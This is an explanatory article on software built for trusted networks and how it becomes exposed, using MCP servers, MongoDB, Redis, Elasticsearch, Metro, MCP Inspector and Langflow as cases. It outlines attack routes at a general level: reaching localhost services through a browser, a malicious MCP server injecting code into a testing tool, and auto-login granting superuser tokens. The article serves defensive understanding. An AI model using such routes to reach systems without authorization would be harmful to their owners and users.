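# Internal-only security assumptions and the spread of AI agent tools

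## What "internal-only" means and how a tool leaves that setting

The internal-only assumption is the belief that only trusted people and programs can reach a piece of software, so it doesn't need to check who is calling. Many databases, test servers and office tools rely on this assumption, and it holds for most of their users. It fails when someone connects the software to a wider network, copies it into another project or lists it where strangers look for tools. The program still answers every caller, but some callers may now be strangers. This problem has become more pressing with the spread of AI agents, which are AI models that act by calling software tools, often over many steps. Agents depend on small programs that people often wrote for one machine, and many of those programs hold passwords to other systems.

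Leaving out the login is often sensible. Somebody has to write and test the code that checks passwords, hand the passwords out, and replace them when they leak, and a tool that one person runs on one computer gains little from this work. The developers of Redis, a popular database, state in its documentation that they meant it for "trusted clients inside trusted environments". Its creator, who blogs as antirez, argued in 2015 that 99.99% of uses were of that kind and that the remaining 0.01% didn't justify the extra complexity. The percentage is rhetorical, but his argument would hold even if the true figure were much lower.

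### Five questions

The assumption looks like a single belief, but it bundles together the answers to five questions:

1. Who can reach the tool? Network settings and firewalls decide this. A firewall is a filter that lets some connections through and blocks the rest.
2. Who is calling? Checking this is authentication, and a login is its familiar form.
3. What may the tool do? That depends on the powers someone has given it, and on authorization, which means deciding what an identified caller may do.
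4. Who has read its warnings? A note such as "do not connect this to the internet" protects only the people who see it.
5. Who maintains it? Somebody has to fix flaws, pass the fixes on, and switch the tool off when nobody needs it any more.

When one person writes a tool and runs it at their own desk, that person is the answer to nearly all of these questions, so the questions never come up. Defaults, which are how software behaves if its user changes no settings, also hide some of the questions by settling them for people who never considered them.

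Companies have long assumed that anyone on the office network is staff. Rose rejects this assumption in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST. Remote workers, employees' own devices and rented cloud machines now sit outside any boundary the company owns, so Rose advises protecting each resource separately instead of relying on network location. A tool without a login has only its network location to protect it.

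### One tool in five places

In an invented example, an analyst at a mail-order company builds a small tool that lets an agent query the company's order database. The analyst asks which products customers returned most often in March. The agent writes a query, the tool runs it and returns the rows, and the agent reads them, perhaps sends another query, and answers. The tool stores the analyst's own password and uses it to get into the database. A password or access token that a tool keeps so that it can act on another system is called a stored credential. The tool itself does not require users to log in, and its instructions begin with "For local use only".

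The analyst builds it as a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers tools or data to AI applications. MCP is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) traces the path of a request. The application passes the person's words to the AI model, which turns them into a structured request. A client library translates that request into an MCP message, and the server matches the message to a tool. The tool's result returns by the same path.

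At first the tool is a local MCP server. According to Google Cloud's *MCP server overview*, a local server typically exchanges messages with the AI application through standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives a program, while a remote server answers at a network address. The analyst's AI application starts the tool and controls the other end of these channels, so an outsider has no network address to connect to. A login between the application and the tool would add little protection. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy notes that a malicious server already runs code on the machine and a malicious application already controls the server it started, so the project's software does not try to defend either against the other. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, calls the all-local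 arrangement appropriate for development and personal use, but adds that its security depends entirely on the machine, so malware on the analyst's laptop would threaten the tool too.

Other local tools listen for network connections on localhost, the address a computer uses to reach itself. A service bound only to localhost refuses direct connections from other machines, but it may still accept connections from other programs on the same machine, as the Model Context Protocol project's *Security Best Practices* notes. Some of those programs, especially web browsers, regularly handle content from strangers. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1617* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a flaw of this kind that let an attacker, in limited circumstances, use the tools of a localhost server that had no login. The maintainers of the affected Python package responded by changing a default,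 which helps people who update and keep the standard settings, but developers with custom set-ups have to switch the protection on themselves.

Then colleagues ask for the tool. The analyst installs it on a shared server and changes two settings. One makes the tool accept network connections, and the other binds it to all interfaces, so that it accepts connections from every network the server is on. The Coalition for Secure AI reports that MCP implementations commonly bind to all interfaces. This is the easy way to give twenty colleagues access, but it also lets every other machine on those networks connect. The company's firewall is now the only barrier between the tool and the internet.

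According to Doppler (2026), a company that sells software for managing credentials, teams deploy a server on the network without authentication because it worked that way on a laptop. The Coalition for Secure AI, by contrast, treats authentication as a requirement once the server runs on another machine. MCP permits servers without authentication. Authorization was still optional in the July 2026 revision of the standard, according to WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) explains that MCP's maintainers strongly recommend it for remote servers. The NSA finds that many implementations have no authentication.

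The tool's permissions grow too. The finance team has its own questions, so somebody replaces the analyst's password with a shared account that can read and change every table. The NSA describes a similar change in a weather tool. A developer deploys it without restrictions because weather data is harmless, and later someone uses it to process information about the people or assets at a location. On the analyst's server, the database's logs now record every query under the shared account, so nobody can tell afterwards which colleague, or whose agent, made it. The Model Context Protocol project lists the need to know who did what among its reasons for adding authorization.

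Next the analyst publishes the code, without the password, in a public repository. Strangers can read the code and run their own copies, but publishing it does not connect them to the team's server. The warning now has to be effective with people who have never met the analyst, and some of them will expect fixes.

A developer at a second company finds the repository and turns it into a template for new projects. The developer copies the shared server's settings along with the code, because the analyst published both, and writes new instructions that omit the old opening line. Soon a copy is running on a rented cloud machine with a public address and no firewall. The server binds to all interfaces, a setting that let colleagues reach it on the analyst's network but now lets anyone on the internet reach the copy. When the analyst later fixes a flaw in the original repository, the fix doesn't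 reach the template or its copies.

It is hard to say how often real tools spread this way, but identical tool lists are possible evidence of copying. For *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026), Censys, a company that scans the internet, compared the tool lists of 12,520 reachable MCP services in April 2026. It found that 42.6% had the same list as at least one other service. Templates would produce such matches, but so would one operator running the same server many times, and Censys found a family of 319 regional deployments with identical tools. The figure is therefore at best an upper limit on copying between unrelated operators.

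Finally, the second developer packages the template and lists it in a registry, a public directory that maps a tool's name to its code or network address. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* gives the example of a weather tool whose name maps to a downloadable package. A listing can also spread to other registries, because the Model Context Protocol project (2025) designed its official registry for other public and private registries to build on. People who choose the order tool from such a list run their own copies with their own databases, and anyone who doesn't change the settings keeps the one the analyst chose for twenty colleagues. If the developer had listed the running server's address instead, other people's agents would connect directly to the second company's database.

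Warnings can also get lost this way. HashiCorp makes Vault, a program for storing passwords and keys, and its *Security model for Vault MCP server* recommends keeping access to that server local. Someone who installs the server from a list may miss this recommendation because they see only a name and a short description. Maintenance also lapses. The NSA notes that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers, and the Coalition for Secure AI warns of servers that keep running after their developers have retired them.

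The table shows the order tool in each of its five places. The tool's code is the same in every row, and "unchanged" means the answer matches the row above.

| Where the tool is | Who can reach it | Who is calling | What it may do | Who has read its warnings | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's laptop | The AI application that started it | The analyst, through that application | Whatever the analyst may do in the order database | The analyst, who wrote them | The analyst |
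| Team server | Anything on the company network | A colleague, an agent or another program; the tool cannot tell which | Read and change every table | The analyst and perhaps a colleague | Unchanged |
| Public repository | Unchanged for the team server; strangers can run their own copies | Unchanged for the team server | Unchanged for the team server | Also strangers who open the instructions | The analyst, now for strangers too |
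| Copied template | Anyone on the internet | Possibly a stranger; the tool cannot tell | Whatever the second company's database password allows | The second developer at most | The second developer, without the analyst's later fixes |
| Registry listing | Whoever each new user's network lets in | Depends on that network; the tool cannot tell | Whatever each new user's password allows | Possibly nobody | The second developer, if still interested |

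### Exposure, missing authentication and compromise

An exposed service is a program that strangers can reach over the internet, whether or not it requires a login. Most websites are exposed on purpose, but news reports that call a server "exposed" often leave readers to conclude that someone has broken into it. A service lacks authentication when it answers without checking who is calling, and this can be true of a service that isn't exposed. The order tool on the team server has no login, but outsiders can't connect to it as long as the firewall works. A service is compromised when someone has abused it, for instance by copying customer records or using its stored credential elsewhere.

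The second company's copy is exposed and lacks authentication from its first day. Establishing whether anyone has compromised it requires separate evidence, such as log entries or altered records. That evidence may not exist, because many MCP implementations keep minimal logs or none, according to the NSA. An owner who sees no sign of abuse therefore has little evidence that none occurred. Compromise can also happen without exposure, through a dishonest colleague or a malicious package installed on a laptop.

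In its advice to companies that scan their own networks, the NSA lists servers without a login, servers with known flaws, unapproved servers and servers with open internet connections as separate findings. One server can fall into all four categories. The analyst's team server has no login and probably was never approved, and a company that searched only for open internet connections would miss it.

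Outside researchers can usually see less than an owner could. In the Censys study, 1,056 services advertised direct database queries, making them the most similar to the order tool. Censys obtained the tool lists without logging in, which shows that strangers could connect and that the servers described their tools to unidentified callers. The researchers did not run any of the tools. Some may have had no live database behind them, and others may have required a further password before doing any work, so the count doesn't show how many databases strangers could have read, or how many they did read.

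## Databases built for trusted networks and found on the open internet

The makers of several popular databases faced this problem more than a decade before MCP existed. MongoDB, Redis and Elasticsearch are NoSQL databases, which store data in simpler or more flexible forms than the linked tables of older products. A developer could install one and start working within minutes, without creating any accounts. Rapid7, a security company, explained in 2017 that most servers of this kind accepted connections from anywhere and required no login, so that people could experiment easily. All three makers later changed their defaults. Since 2015, researchers have counted open databases, which strangers can reach and use without a login. These counts provide about a decade of evidence on what such changes achieve.

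### MongoDB and the ransom waves

Shodan is a search engine for machines connected to the internet. In July 2015, Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!* reported nearly 30,000 open MongoDB databases, which together held 595.2 terabytes. The number surprised John Matherly, who wrote the post, because MongoDB's published settings file already set the program to listen only on localhost. He downloaded older versions to find out when this setting had reached users, and found that version 2.4.14, from April 2015, still listened on all network interfaces. A user, Roman Shtylman, had asked for a safer setting in February 2012, and the company took more than two years to make the change. Someone had pointed out in an even earlier request in MongoDB's issue tracker that anyone in the world could connect.

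The change also came in two stages. According to MongoDB's release notes, from version 2.6 only the official packages for the Red Hat and Debian families of Linux bound to localhost by default. Every other download kept the old behaviour until version 3.6, so copies of the same version could have different defaults depending on the package.

Neither stage could help people who stayed on old software. About 40% of the databases Matherly found ran version 1.8.1, which was already very old in 2015. Most ran on rented cloud machines, and he guessed that hosting companies seldom updated the ready-made machine images customers used to start their servers.

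A month later the Swiss security firm BinaryEdge published its own survey. SiliconANGLE's *Configuration problems leaking Big Data all over the Web* (2015) reported that it found more than 39,000 exposed MongoDB databases and 35,330 Redis servers without a login, and SecurityWeek also reported 8,990 Elasticsearch servers. The owners ranged from small businesses to very large companies. Henriques, a BinaryEdge researcher, told The Register (2015) that the developers of Redis and some of the other products clearly warned against exposing them, and that organisations ignored the warnings. Some may have, but owners who started a server from someone else's machine image may never have seen the warnings.

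Attackers began to make money from these databases at the end of 2016, using programs that connected to an open database, deleted its contents and left a note demanding payment in bitcoin. They didn't need to break in, because the databases ran commands from anyone who connected. SecurityWeek's *MongoDB Tightens Security Amid New Database Attacks* reported that this first wave hit more than 33,000 MongoDB databases within weeks. Rapid7 scanned the internet in January 2017 and found that attackers were holding to ransom half of about 56,000 MongoDB servers, 58% of about 18,000 Elasticsearch servers and 10% of about 4,500 servers running CouchDB, another NoSQL database.

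The ransom notes usually promised to return a copy of the data. Victor Gevers, who worked with other volunteers to help the victims, found that the attackers had erased the data without keeping a copy, so paying did not recover it. Rapid7 described cases in which several groups had attacked the same server in turn.

A second wave began in late August 2017, when three new groups hit more than 26,000 databases in less than a week. By then the volunteers had recorded nearly 76,000 attacks. The number of victims must be lower, because some owners restored their data without securing the database and lost it again.

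MongoDB responded by extending the localhost default to every download in version 3.6. In TNW's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017), co-founder Eliot Horowitz said that owners now had to turn on networking deliberately, but if they did so without also turning on authentication, "we can't help you at that point". A writer at Percona, a company that supports and distributes databases, doubted that the change was a big deal, since the Linux packages had bound to localhost for years.

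The new default also stopped some working systems from connecting, so the release notes explained how to undo it. Someone filed a request in MongoDB's tracker pointing out that readers who followed these instructions before setting up a password could open their databases to strangers. The notes now include a warning to secure the database first.

Such attacks continued after 2021, though they were in the news less often. In *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back*, a report from the security company Flare, Morag (2026) used Shodan to find more than 200,000 publicly discoverable MongoDB servers. About 3,100 of them (roughly 1.5%) were fully open. Attackers had wiped 1,416 of the open servers (46%, or about 0.7% of all the discoverable ones) and left ransom notes. Nearly all the notes asked for about $500, and more than 98% named the same bitcoin wallet, so one person or group was probably behind most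 of them.

Flare also put decoy databases online, and attackers left ransom notes in all of them within days. If attackers work that fast, most open servers should have held a note, but more than half did not. Morag suggests that some owners had paid, and calculates that the attacker could have earned up to $842,000. That figure assumes that every owner of a server without a note paid and then left the database open. Some of these servers may instead have been new, or decoys run by other researchers, or databases whose owners had restored the data and not yet been attacked again.

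### Redis and protected mode

In a 2015 post in which he defended leaving security to the network, Redis's creator, antirez, showed that a stranger who could connect to an unprotected Redis server could take control of the machine it ran on. He had worked out the attack in about five minutes. People kept sending him reports of small flaws, and he wanted to show that these hardly mattered in software that was "totally insecure" once outsiders could reach it.

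He had already tried a partial version of a safer default. The sample settings file that came with Redis bound the server to localhost, but a server started without the file still bound to all interfaces, because he didn't want to annoy developers. He expected the file to help little, since people who couldn't connect from another machine would delete the localhost line and restart. He described the problem as a compromise between convenience for people who know what they are doing and protection for people who don't, and admitted that he favoured the first group.

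The post had a large effect on the number of exposed Redis servers. Fiebig and Feldmann tracked that number in *A One-Year Perspective on Exposed In-memory Key-Value Stores*, using daily counts from scans by the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, from February 2015 to April 2016. The number rose by about 62 a day until early November 2015. News sites then reported the attack, and by early January the number had dropped by 30,575, to less than a third of its peak. It then began rising again by about 109 a day. Memcached, a similar program that this attack didn't affect, showed no such fall.

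Publicity therefore seems to have caused the drop, although some owners may have acted only after attackers had copied the published method. Fiebig and Feldmann estimate that administrators' awareness of the danger lasted about a month. All of this happened before Redis released its new protection, so a before-and-after comparison will give very different results depending on whether the "before" figure comes from early November 2015 or January 2016.

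The new protection, called protected mode, applies when a Redis server has no password and nobody has chosen which network addresses it should listen on. The server still accepts connections from other machines, but replies only with an error message that explains the refusal and lists fixes, such as setting a password. In a 2018 post, antirez wrote that a bare "connection refused" leaves users guessing, and that many would respond by opening the server to everyone. He hoped that an explanation in the error itself would reach people who had never read the documentation.

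Redis almost certainly introduced protected mode in version 3.2.0, whose release notice is dated 6 May 2016 (antirez, 2016, *Redis 3.2.0*). Redis's documentation gives that version, and a Redis newsletter from early 2016 described the feature while 3.2 was still a release candidate, adding that earlier versions would not get it. *The Number of Unsecured Redis Servers Keeps Declining* (Haber, 2020), a post on the Redis company's blog, instead credits version 4.0 and says the developers later added the feature to 3.2.0.

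Two years after that release, antirez checked whether his idea had worked. The security firm Incapsula had found that malware had infected 75% of the Redis servers open to the internet, and headlines were reporting this as 75% of all Redis servers. His first searches on Shodan encouraged him, because most of the version 4.0 servers he found replied with the refusal message. But Shodan's breakdown of open servers by version included a great many running 4.0, though fewer than were running 3.0.

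Some of these owners had never chosen to disable protected mode. He learned that the installation scripts for some virtual machine images disabled it, because people wanted Redis to work over the network straight away. When such an image became popular, everyone who used it got an open server without knowing. Other people didn't know they had installed Redis, because it came as part of something else. He concluded that a safe default that is easy to disable reduces the number of incidents "by some percentage" but doesn't make them rare.

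Haber's post is an example of how easy it is to blame the wrong person. He argued that if a server running Redis 3.2.0 or later was exposed, its administrators had deliberately disabled protected mode and set no password. The next day, he wrote in *Bring back protected mode* (itamarhaber, 2020) that the official Redis container image disabled protected mode for everyone who used it, and asked for the mode to be restored.

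People who switch protected mode off often have a good reason in their own setting. Van der Waa turned it off for a software project's private development set-up, where he saw no security implication (*fix(docker): don't run redis with protected mode*). In *Redis template no longer works for separate data container*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, one participant called protected mode overkill because the container wasn't exposing Redis to anyone, and proposed a shared base image without it. Both were probably right about the set-ups they had in mind, but a shared image may end up in set-ups its author never considered.

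A Rapid7 scan from April 2020 allows a rough estimate of how much protected mode achieved. It found 102,801 Redis servers on the internet. About 75% required a password, 9,255 were in protected mode and refused outside connections, and 13,590 gave out information about themselves without a password. Rapid7's list of the 30 most common versions in this last group covers 10,838 servers, of which 6,047 (56%) ran version 3.2 or later. Those versions include protected mode, but someone had disabled it or chosen settings under which it doesn't apply. So for every three servers that protected mode was guarding, at least two others had the feature and were open anyway.

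### Elasticsearch and the paid login

Price was another obstacle to securing Elasticsearch, a database for searching and analysing large collections of text and logs. Its maker, Elastic, charged for user accounts and encrypted connections, so users of the free edition had to buy a subscription, add a separate security product or rely on the network for protection. Elastic made these features free in versions 6.8.0 and 7.1.0, which The Hacker News (2019) reported in May of that year, but owners still had to switch them on.

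Elastic's *Getting started with security enabled by default in three easy steps* (2021) describes how open databases typically came about. People build a trial version on a local network with sample data and see no reason to secure it. The project attracts interest and money and eventually becomes the live system, but by then nobody is thinking about security. The analyst's order tool moved from trial to live use in the same way when colleagues asked for it.

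Elastic turned security on by default in version 8.0, which Java Advent (2022) dates to the beginning of 2022. When a new installation first starts, the software creates a password and encryption keys unique to that installation. Unique passwords matter because a standard one would soon be public knowledge. According to Elastic, the automatic set-up runs only for new installations. A database upgraded from an earlier version keeps its old settings, so the owners who had gone longest without a login got no protection unless they acted themselves.

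Requiring a login by default goes further than the changes to MongoDB and Redis, which limited who could reach the software by default. An owner who opens the network removes that protection, but a default login still works unless the owner removes it too. A login also takes some effort from every user, including those whose networks are private, which is why antirez resisted it. The same trade-off appears in newer software such as Ray, an AI computing framework with an optional login.

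### How container images passed the open setting on

A safe default protects only the people who receive it, and many people get their databases from someone other than the maker. A common source is a container image, which packages a program with its settings. Each container started from an image normally has its own private network. Docker Hub is a large public library of these images.

Inside a container, localhost means the container itself, so a database bound to localhost refuses connections even from an application in a neighboring container. Image authors therefore often bind the database to all interfaces, which is harmless as long as outsiders can't reach the container's private network. A user may then expose the container on the host machine's network so that something else can reach it. If that machine is on the internet, no firewall blocks the connection and the user hasn't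 set a password, anyone can access the database.

Over three months, Morag found 763 images on Docker Hub that started MongoDB with this open setting and no login. They came from only 30 accounts. Most looked like personal experiments and had a few hundred downloads each, but two widely used projects had more than 15,000 each. These images override the localhost default that MongoDB introduced in 3.6, so their users get the image author's setting instead. Unsafe defaults in MCP server code can spread in the same way when people copy the code.

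The 763 images don't by themselves explain the 3,100 open servers, because one download may lead to no running database or to several, and Morag didn't trace any open server to a particular image. He searched for only one way of writing the setting, so more images probably have the same weakness. Docker (2025) has since tightened its network defaults so that containers aren't reachable from local networks by accident. Users can still connect a container to the outside on purpose, and most have to if anything else is going to use the database.

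### What the safer defaults achieved

Safer defaults appear to have helped, but they haven't solved the problem. It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to them, mainly because the scans measured different things.

| Date | Database | Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | MongoDB | Shodan | Servers without a login | Nearly 30,000 |
| August 2015 | MongoDB | SiliconANGLE, citing BinaryEdge | Exposed databases | More than 39,000 |
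| January 2017 | MongoDB | Rapid7 | All servers found, half of them held to ransom | About 56,000 |
| January 2026 | MongoDB | Morag, using Shodan | Fully open servers | About 3,100 |
| August 2015 | Redis | SiliconANGLE, citing BinaryEdge | Servers without a login | 35,330 |
| April 2020 | Redis | Rapid7 | Servers that answered strangers | 13,590 |
| April 2020 | Redis | Haber, citing Trend Micro | Unsecured servers | More than 8,000 |

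The last two rows show how much the counts depend on the method. Rapid7 and the security firm Trend Micro published Redis figures from about the same time, and one is more than 50% larger than the other. Haber saw a declining trend in the Trend Micro figure, but the earlier counts he cited rose from 9,916 to 17,443 in a year. Rapid7's MongoDB figure is also hard to compare with the rest, because the company didn't say how many of the 56,000 servers required a login, and only the half that attackers had seized were certainly open.

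The two MongoDB counts that used Shodan are the most comparable. They fell from nearly 30,000 open servers in 2015 to about 3,100 in 2026, a drop of about 90%, which is too large to dismiss as a difference in method. The cause is much harder to identify, because in those years MongoDB extended its localhost default to every download, attackers wiped tens of thousands of databases, and the press covered the attacks heavily.

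The ransom attacks seem to have caused much of the fall in exposed data. MongoDB's total fell from 595.2 terabytes in 2015 to 24 in 2018, when version 3.6 was still new, and then to 12.5 in 2020. Shodan's *Elastic Data Exposure Grows to 3.2 PB*, which gives the two later figures, attributes the low level in 2018 to the attacks. But wiping a database lowers this total even if the server stays exposed, so part of the fall may reflect deleted data rather than better security.

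The amount of exposed data can grow while the number of exposed servers falls. Shodan also tracked HDFS, a system for spreading very large files over many machines. Between 2018 and 2020, the number of exposed HDFS clusters fell from about 4,000 to about 800, while the data on them grew from 5.1 to 13.1 petabytes. Exposed Elasticsearch data more than tripled over the same two years, from 904 terabytes to 3.2 petabytes, even though the login became free partway through. Few owners may have used the free login, or those who didn't may simply have been storing more. Both Elasticsearch figures predate version 8.0, so they don't measure the effect of turning the login on by default.

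An academic survey from the same period, *NoSQL Breakdown* (Carminati, Polino and Zanero, 2020), avoids some of these problems by describing its sample precisely. It scanned 67,725,641 addresses belonging to several cloud providers between October 2019 and March 2020 and found 12,276 misconfigured databases, or about one for every 5,500 addresses. Most of those addresses presumably had no database, so this ratio doesn't measure the share of databases that were misconfigured. It also can't be compared with Morag's 1.5%, which is a share of MongoDB servers.

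The survey also found 742 websites with links to databases that anonymous users could change. The study calls these sites potentially vulnerable. Someone who can change the database behind a website may be able to change what its visitors see.

The clearest evidence on defaults comes from web-based administration tools, which have the same weakness. Karl, Musch and colleagues (2022), in *No Keys to the Kingdom Required*, scanned the internet in June 2021 for 18 such products and found 4,221 installations that strangers could control. Products with unsafe defaults generally did much worse. About 60% of the exposed installations of Hadoop, the data-processing system that includes HDFS, lacked authentication, compared with 0.1% for Kubernetes, which manages containers and has a safer default. This comparison probably overstates the effect of defaults, because people who expose a product on purpose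 are more likely to have secured it. Kubernetes is probably exposed on purpose more often, since the scan found more than 700,000 installations of it and only 923 of Hadoop.

Jupyter Notebook, a tool for writing and running code in a web browser, offers a fairer test because it changed its default. In December 2016 it began creating a password automatically. By 2021 only 3.3% of the exposed notebooks that Karl and colleagues found lacked authentication. They attribute 80% of those unprotected notebooks to the fewer than 5% of installations that ran very old versions, and conclude that changing defaults is "effective, but slow".

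However, the same study also found that most of the insecure notebooks ran releases from slightly after the change, which require a password unless someone removes it. Both findings can be true only if "very old" includes those releases, in which case many of the remaining open notebooks belonged to people who had undone the new default. The researchers found many users complaining that the update had locked them out of notebooks they had used for years. The accepted answer to one such user's question, on a page with over 80,000 views, explained how to remove the password and warned that doing so was very unsafe.

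Progress is also slow because many owners don't update their software. Karl and colleagues checked the 4,221 vulnerable installations every three hours for four weeks, and more than half were still online and vulnerable at the end. Only 101 of the 4,221 (2.4%) were updated in that time, so even a perfectly secure default in the next release would have reached very few.

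## Development servers and debugging tools that others could reach

Database owners have some reason to think about who can read their data, because it is information somebody wants to keep. Programmers also use tools that store very little. A development server runs an unfinished app on the programmer's own computer and updates it whenever the code changes. A debugging tool sends test messages to a program and displays the replies. The programmer may start such a tool several times a day and stop it an hour later. Because one person uses the tool on their own computer for short sessions, a login would mostly be an extra step.

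Development servers and debugging tools are often more powerful than a database. They start programs, run new code and open files, as development requires. A stranger who reaches one may gain access to everything the programmer can access on that machine, including source code and passwords. This happened in different ways with Metro, MCP Inspector and Langflow.

### Metro and the wrong address on the screen

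Metro is the development server for React Native, a framework for building phone apps. It sends the app's code to a real or simulated phone, and sends it again after each change. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability CVE-2025-11953 Puts React Native Developers at Risk* (2025) describes a flaw in the package that programmers commonly use to start Metro. The package had about two million downloads a week. CVE-2025-11953 is the flaw's identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

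Two mistakes combined to cause the problem. One function of the server opened web pages on the programmer's computer and passed the address it received to the operating system without checking it. A caller could therefore run commands by sending something other than a web address. The effect was worst on Windows. On macOS and Linux, JFrog managed only to start programs with limited control over what they did, and in versions before 17.0.0 a caller could start only programs already on the machine.

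JFrog notes that attackers can usually exploit flaws like this in development servers only from the programmer's own machine. Metro's server, however, listened on all interfaces. Its start-up message gave the address as localhost, so programmers who read it would have wrongly thought other machines couldn't connect. If the programmer hadn't chosen an address, the code put "localhost" in the message but passed no address to the server, which then accepted connections from anywhere.

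A programmer may have good reason to let a development server accept outside connections, such as testing an app on a real phone over the office Wi-Fi, but the code JFrog quotes looks more like an oversight than a decision. JFrog reported the binding problem separately and received the rating "Informative", which reporting programmes generally use for findings that need no fix. JFrog itself says the problem was small on its own.

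JFrog published its findings on 4 November 2025. SecurityWeek reported that VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, saw the first attempts about seven weeks later, on 21 December, and more activity on 4 and 21 January. VulnCheck added that public discussion in late January still mostly treated the risk as theoretical. On 5 February 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. NVD's *CVE-2025-11953*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives 26 February as the deadline for federal civilian agencies to act on it. Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, passed on VulnCheck's warning in *React Native Vulnerability Actively Exploited in the Wild* (2026), also on 5 February.

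Indusface's *CVE-2025-11953*, a page from a security vendor, reports nearly 3,500 Metro servers reachable from the internet. That is few compared with two million weekly downloads, although many downloads come from automated systems. The count doesn't show how many of these servers ran a vulnerable version. It also leaves out laptops on office, university and café networks, which an internet scan can't reach but others on the same network perhaps can. That group is probably much larger, since people run Metro on laptops.

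Version 20.0.0 of the package fixed the command flaw. JFrog still recommends setting Metro to listen only on localhost "for improved security", which suggests that the update didn't change the network default. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in React Native CLI NPM Package* recommends the same setting as a stopgap for people who can't update. Even after the fix, other machines could apparently still reach the server by default, and Metro had no way to identify callers.

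### MCP Inspector and the limits of localhost

Strangers may be able to reach a service through the user's web browser even if it listens only on localhost. Researchers found such a route in MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers. The Inspector consists of a web page, where the developer chooses an MCP server and tries its tools, and a proxy program, which starts that server and passes messages to and from it.

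The Inspector's proxy starts programs on request, and before version 0.14.1 it did so for anyone who could send it a request, because it never checked who the sender was. Strangers could therefore run commands by using the proxy as its developers intended, whereas in Metro they could do so only because of a coding mistake. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) lists releases from 0.0.1 to 0.14.0 as affected and rates the severity 9.4 out of 10.

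Tenable, the security company that first reported the flaw, found that the proxy listened on all interfaces by default, so anyone on the same network could use it. It also found the route through the browser. Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, explained that this route worked even if the proxy listened only on localhost.

It worked because a browser runs a web page's code on the visitor's computer, and that code can send requests to other addresses, including those of programs on the same computer. These requests start inside the machine, so neither a localhost binding nor a company firewall stops them. Browsers limit what one website can do to another, but they rely partly on the receiving program to specify which sites it accepts, and the Inspector's proxy accepted all sites. Lumelsky also blamed a 19-year-old weakness in how browsers handle requests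 to local programs, which the makers of Chrome and Firefox still hadn't fixed in June 2025. A developer who opened a malicious page while the Inspector was running could give an attacker control of the whole computer.

The Inspector's instructions already included a warning not to expose the proxy to untrusted networks, because it can start programs on the machine. The warning appears in copies of two vulnerable versions on the website of Socket, a software security company. The advice was hard to follow because the proxy listened by default on every network the computer was on, so a developer who joined conference Wi-Fi went against it without changing any settings. Even a developer who followed it by working on a private home network could still be attacked by opening a malicious web page.

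Many users probably never saw the warning. Lumelsky points out that the quickstart guide for Anthropic's Python MCP software told developers to run a command that launched the Inspector automatically. They therefore had no need to look up the Inspector's own instructions.

Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* used Shodan to count 560 Inspector installations on the internet, most of them in the United States and China. The company cautioned that some might not be vulnerable, because it didn't know their versions. An internet scan can't count the developers who could be attacked through their browsers, since their computers may accept no outside connections. Tenable's figure of more than 38,000 downloads a week suggests that far more than 560 developers were at risk in this way. Tenable and Lumelsky demonstrated attacks, but neither reported a real victim.

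According to the timeline in Tenable's *Anthropic MCP Inspector Remote Code Execution*, Tenable and Anthropic spent most of March 2025 discussing which disclosure policy would apply. Tenable sent the details of the weakness on 26 March, and Anthropic confirmed the fix 79 days later, on 13 June. Lumelsky's company, Oligo, had independently reported the same weakness in April.

Version 0.14.1 made three changes, which the MCP Inspector project describes in its updated instructions:

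- The proxy creates a random session token each time it starts and rejects requests that don't include it.
- It listens only on localhost.
- It checks which web page a request comes from and by default accepts only the Inspector's own.

The token matters most because it is the only one of these changes that requires the caller to provide a secret. Lumelsky compares it with the one in Jupyter Notebook, which many users complained about. The Inspector's developers made theirs easy to use by having the program print a link that already contains the token. Users can still disable or loosen each protection, but the setting that disables the token has "dangerously" in its name.

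Anthropic's update didn't reach everyone at once because some projects include their own copy of the Inspector. Lumelsky advised developers to update every copy separately.

Later in 2025 the Inspector needed another fix, for a flaw that the token probably couldn't have guarded against. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Modelcontextprotocol/Inspector package* describes how a malicious MCP server could send back a reply that inserted code into the Inspector's own web page, where the code could use the proxy to run commands. The token can't distinguish the Inspector's code from malicious code running in the same page. Binding to localhost doesn't help either, because the developer opens the connection from their own machine to try out a server. Version 0.16.6 fixed the flaw by checking such replies more strictly.

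### Langflow and the login that let everyone in

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents and automated workflows. Unlike Metro and older versions of the Inspector, it has user accounts and passwords, so a company listing its tools that lacked a login might well have left it out. But Langflow's automatic login feature, which was on by default up to version 1.12.8, signed in every visitor without a password as a superuser, an account with full control. According to the setting's description in Langflow's code, it "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments".

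For one person trying out Langflow on a laptop, this saves a step and does little harm, but on a shared server it makes every caller an administrator. IBM handles reports of flaws in Langflow, and its *Security Bulletin* on CVE-2026-9103 reports that anyone who could reach a server with the default setting could obtain a superuser token valid for 365 days. Langflow also accepted requests from any website, so a malicious page could have stolen such a token through a user's browser, much as with the Inspector.

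Automatic login also made other flaws worse. In July, IBM (2026) reported that strangers could use it with a code-checking function to run their own programs on any Langflow server with default settings. A similar flaw affected custom components, the pieces of code that users add to their workflows. IBM responded partly by letting only administrators create them, but this does little when automatic login makes every visitor an administrator. Version 1.10.1 fixed the flaw reported in July, but automatic login stayed on by default for almost four more months.

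Langflow's developers also tried to restrict some functions to callers on localhost. One of these checks contained a mistake, and AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* lists the resulting bypass, which let an attacker create settings for MCP servers.

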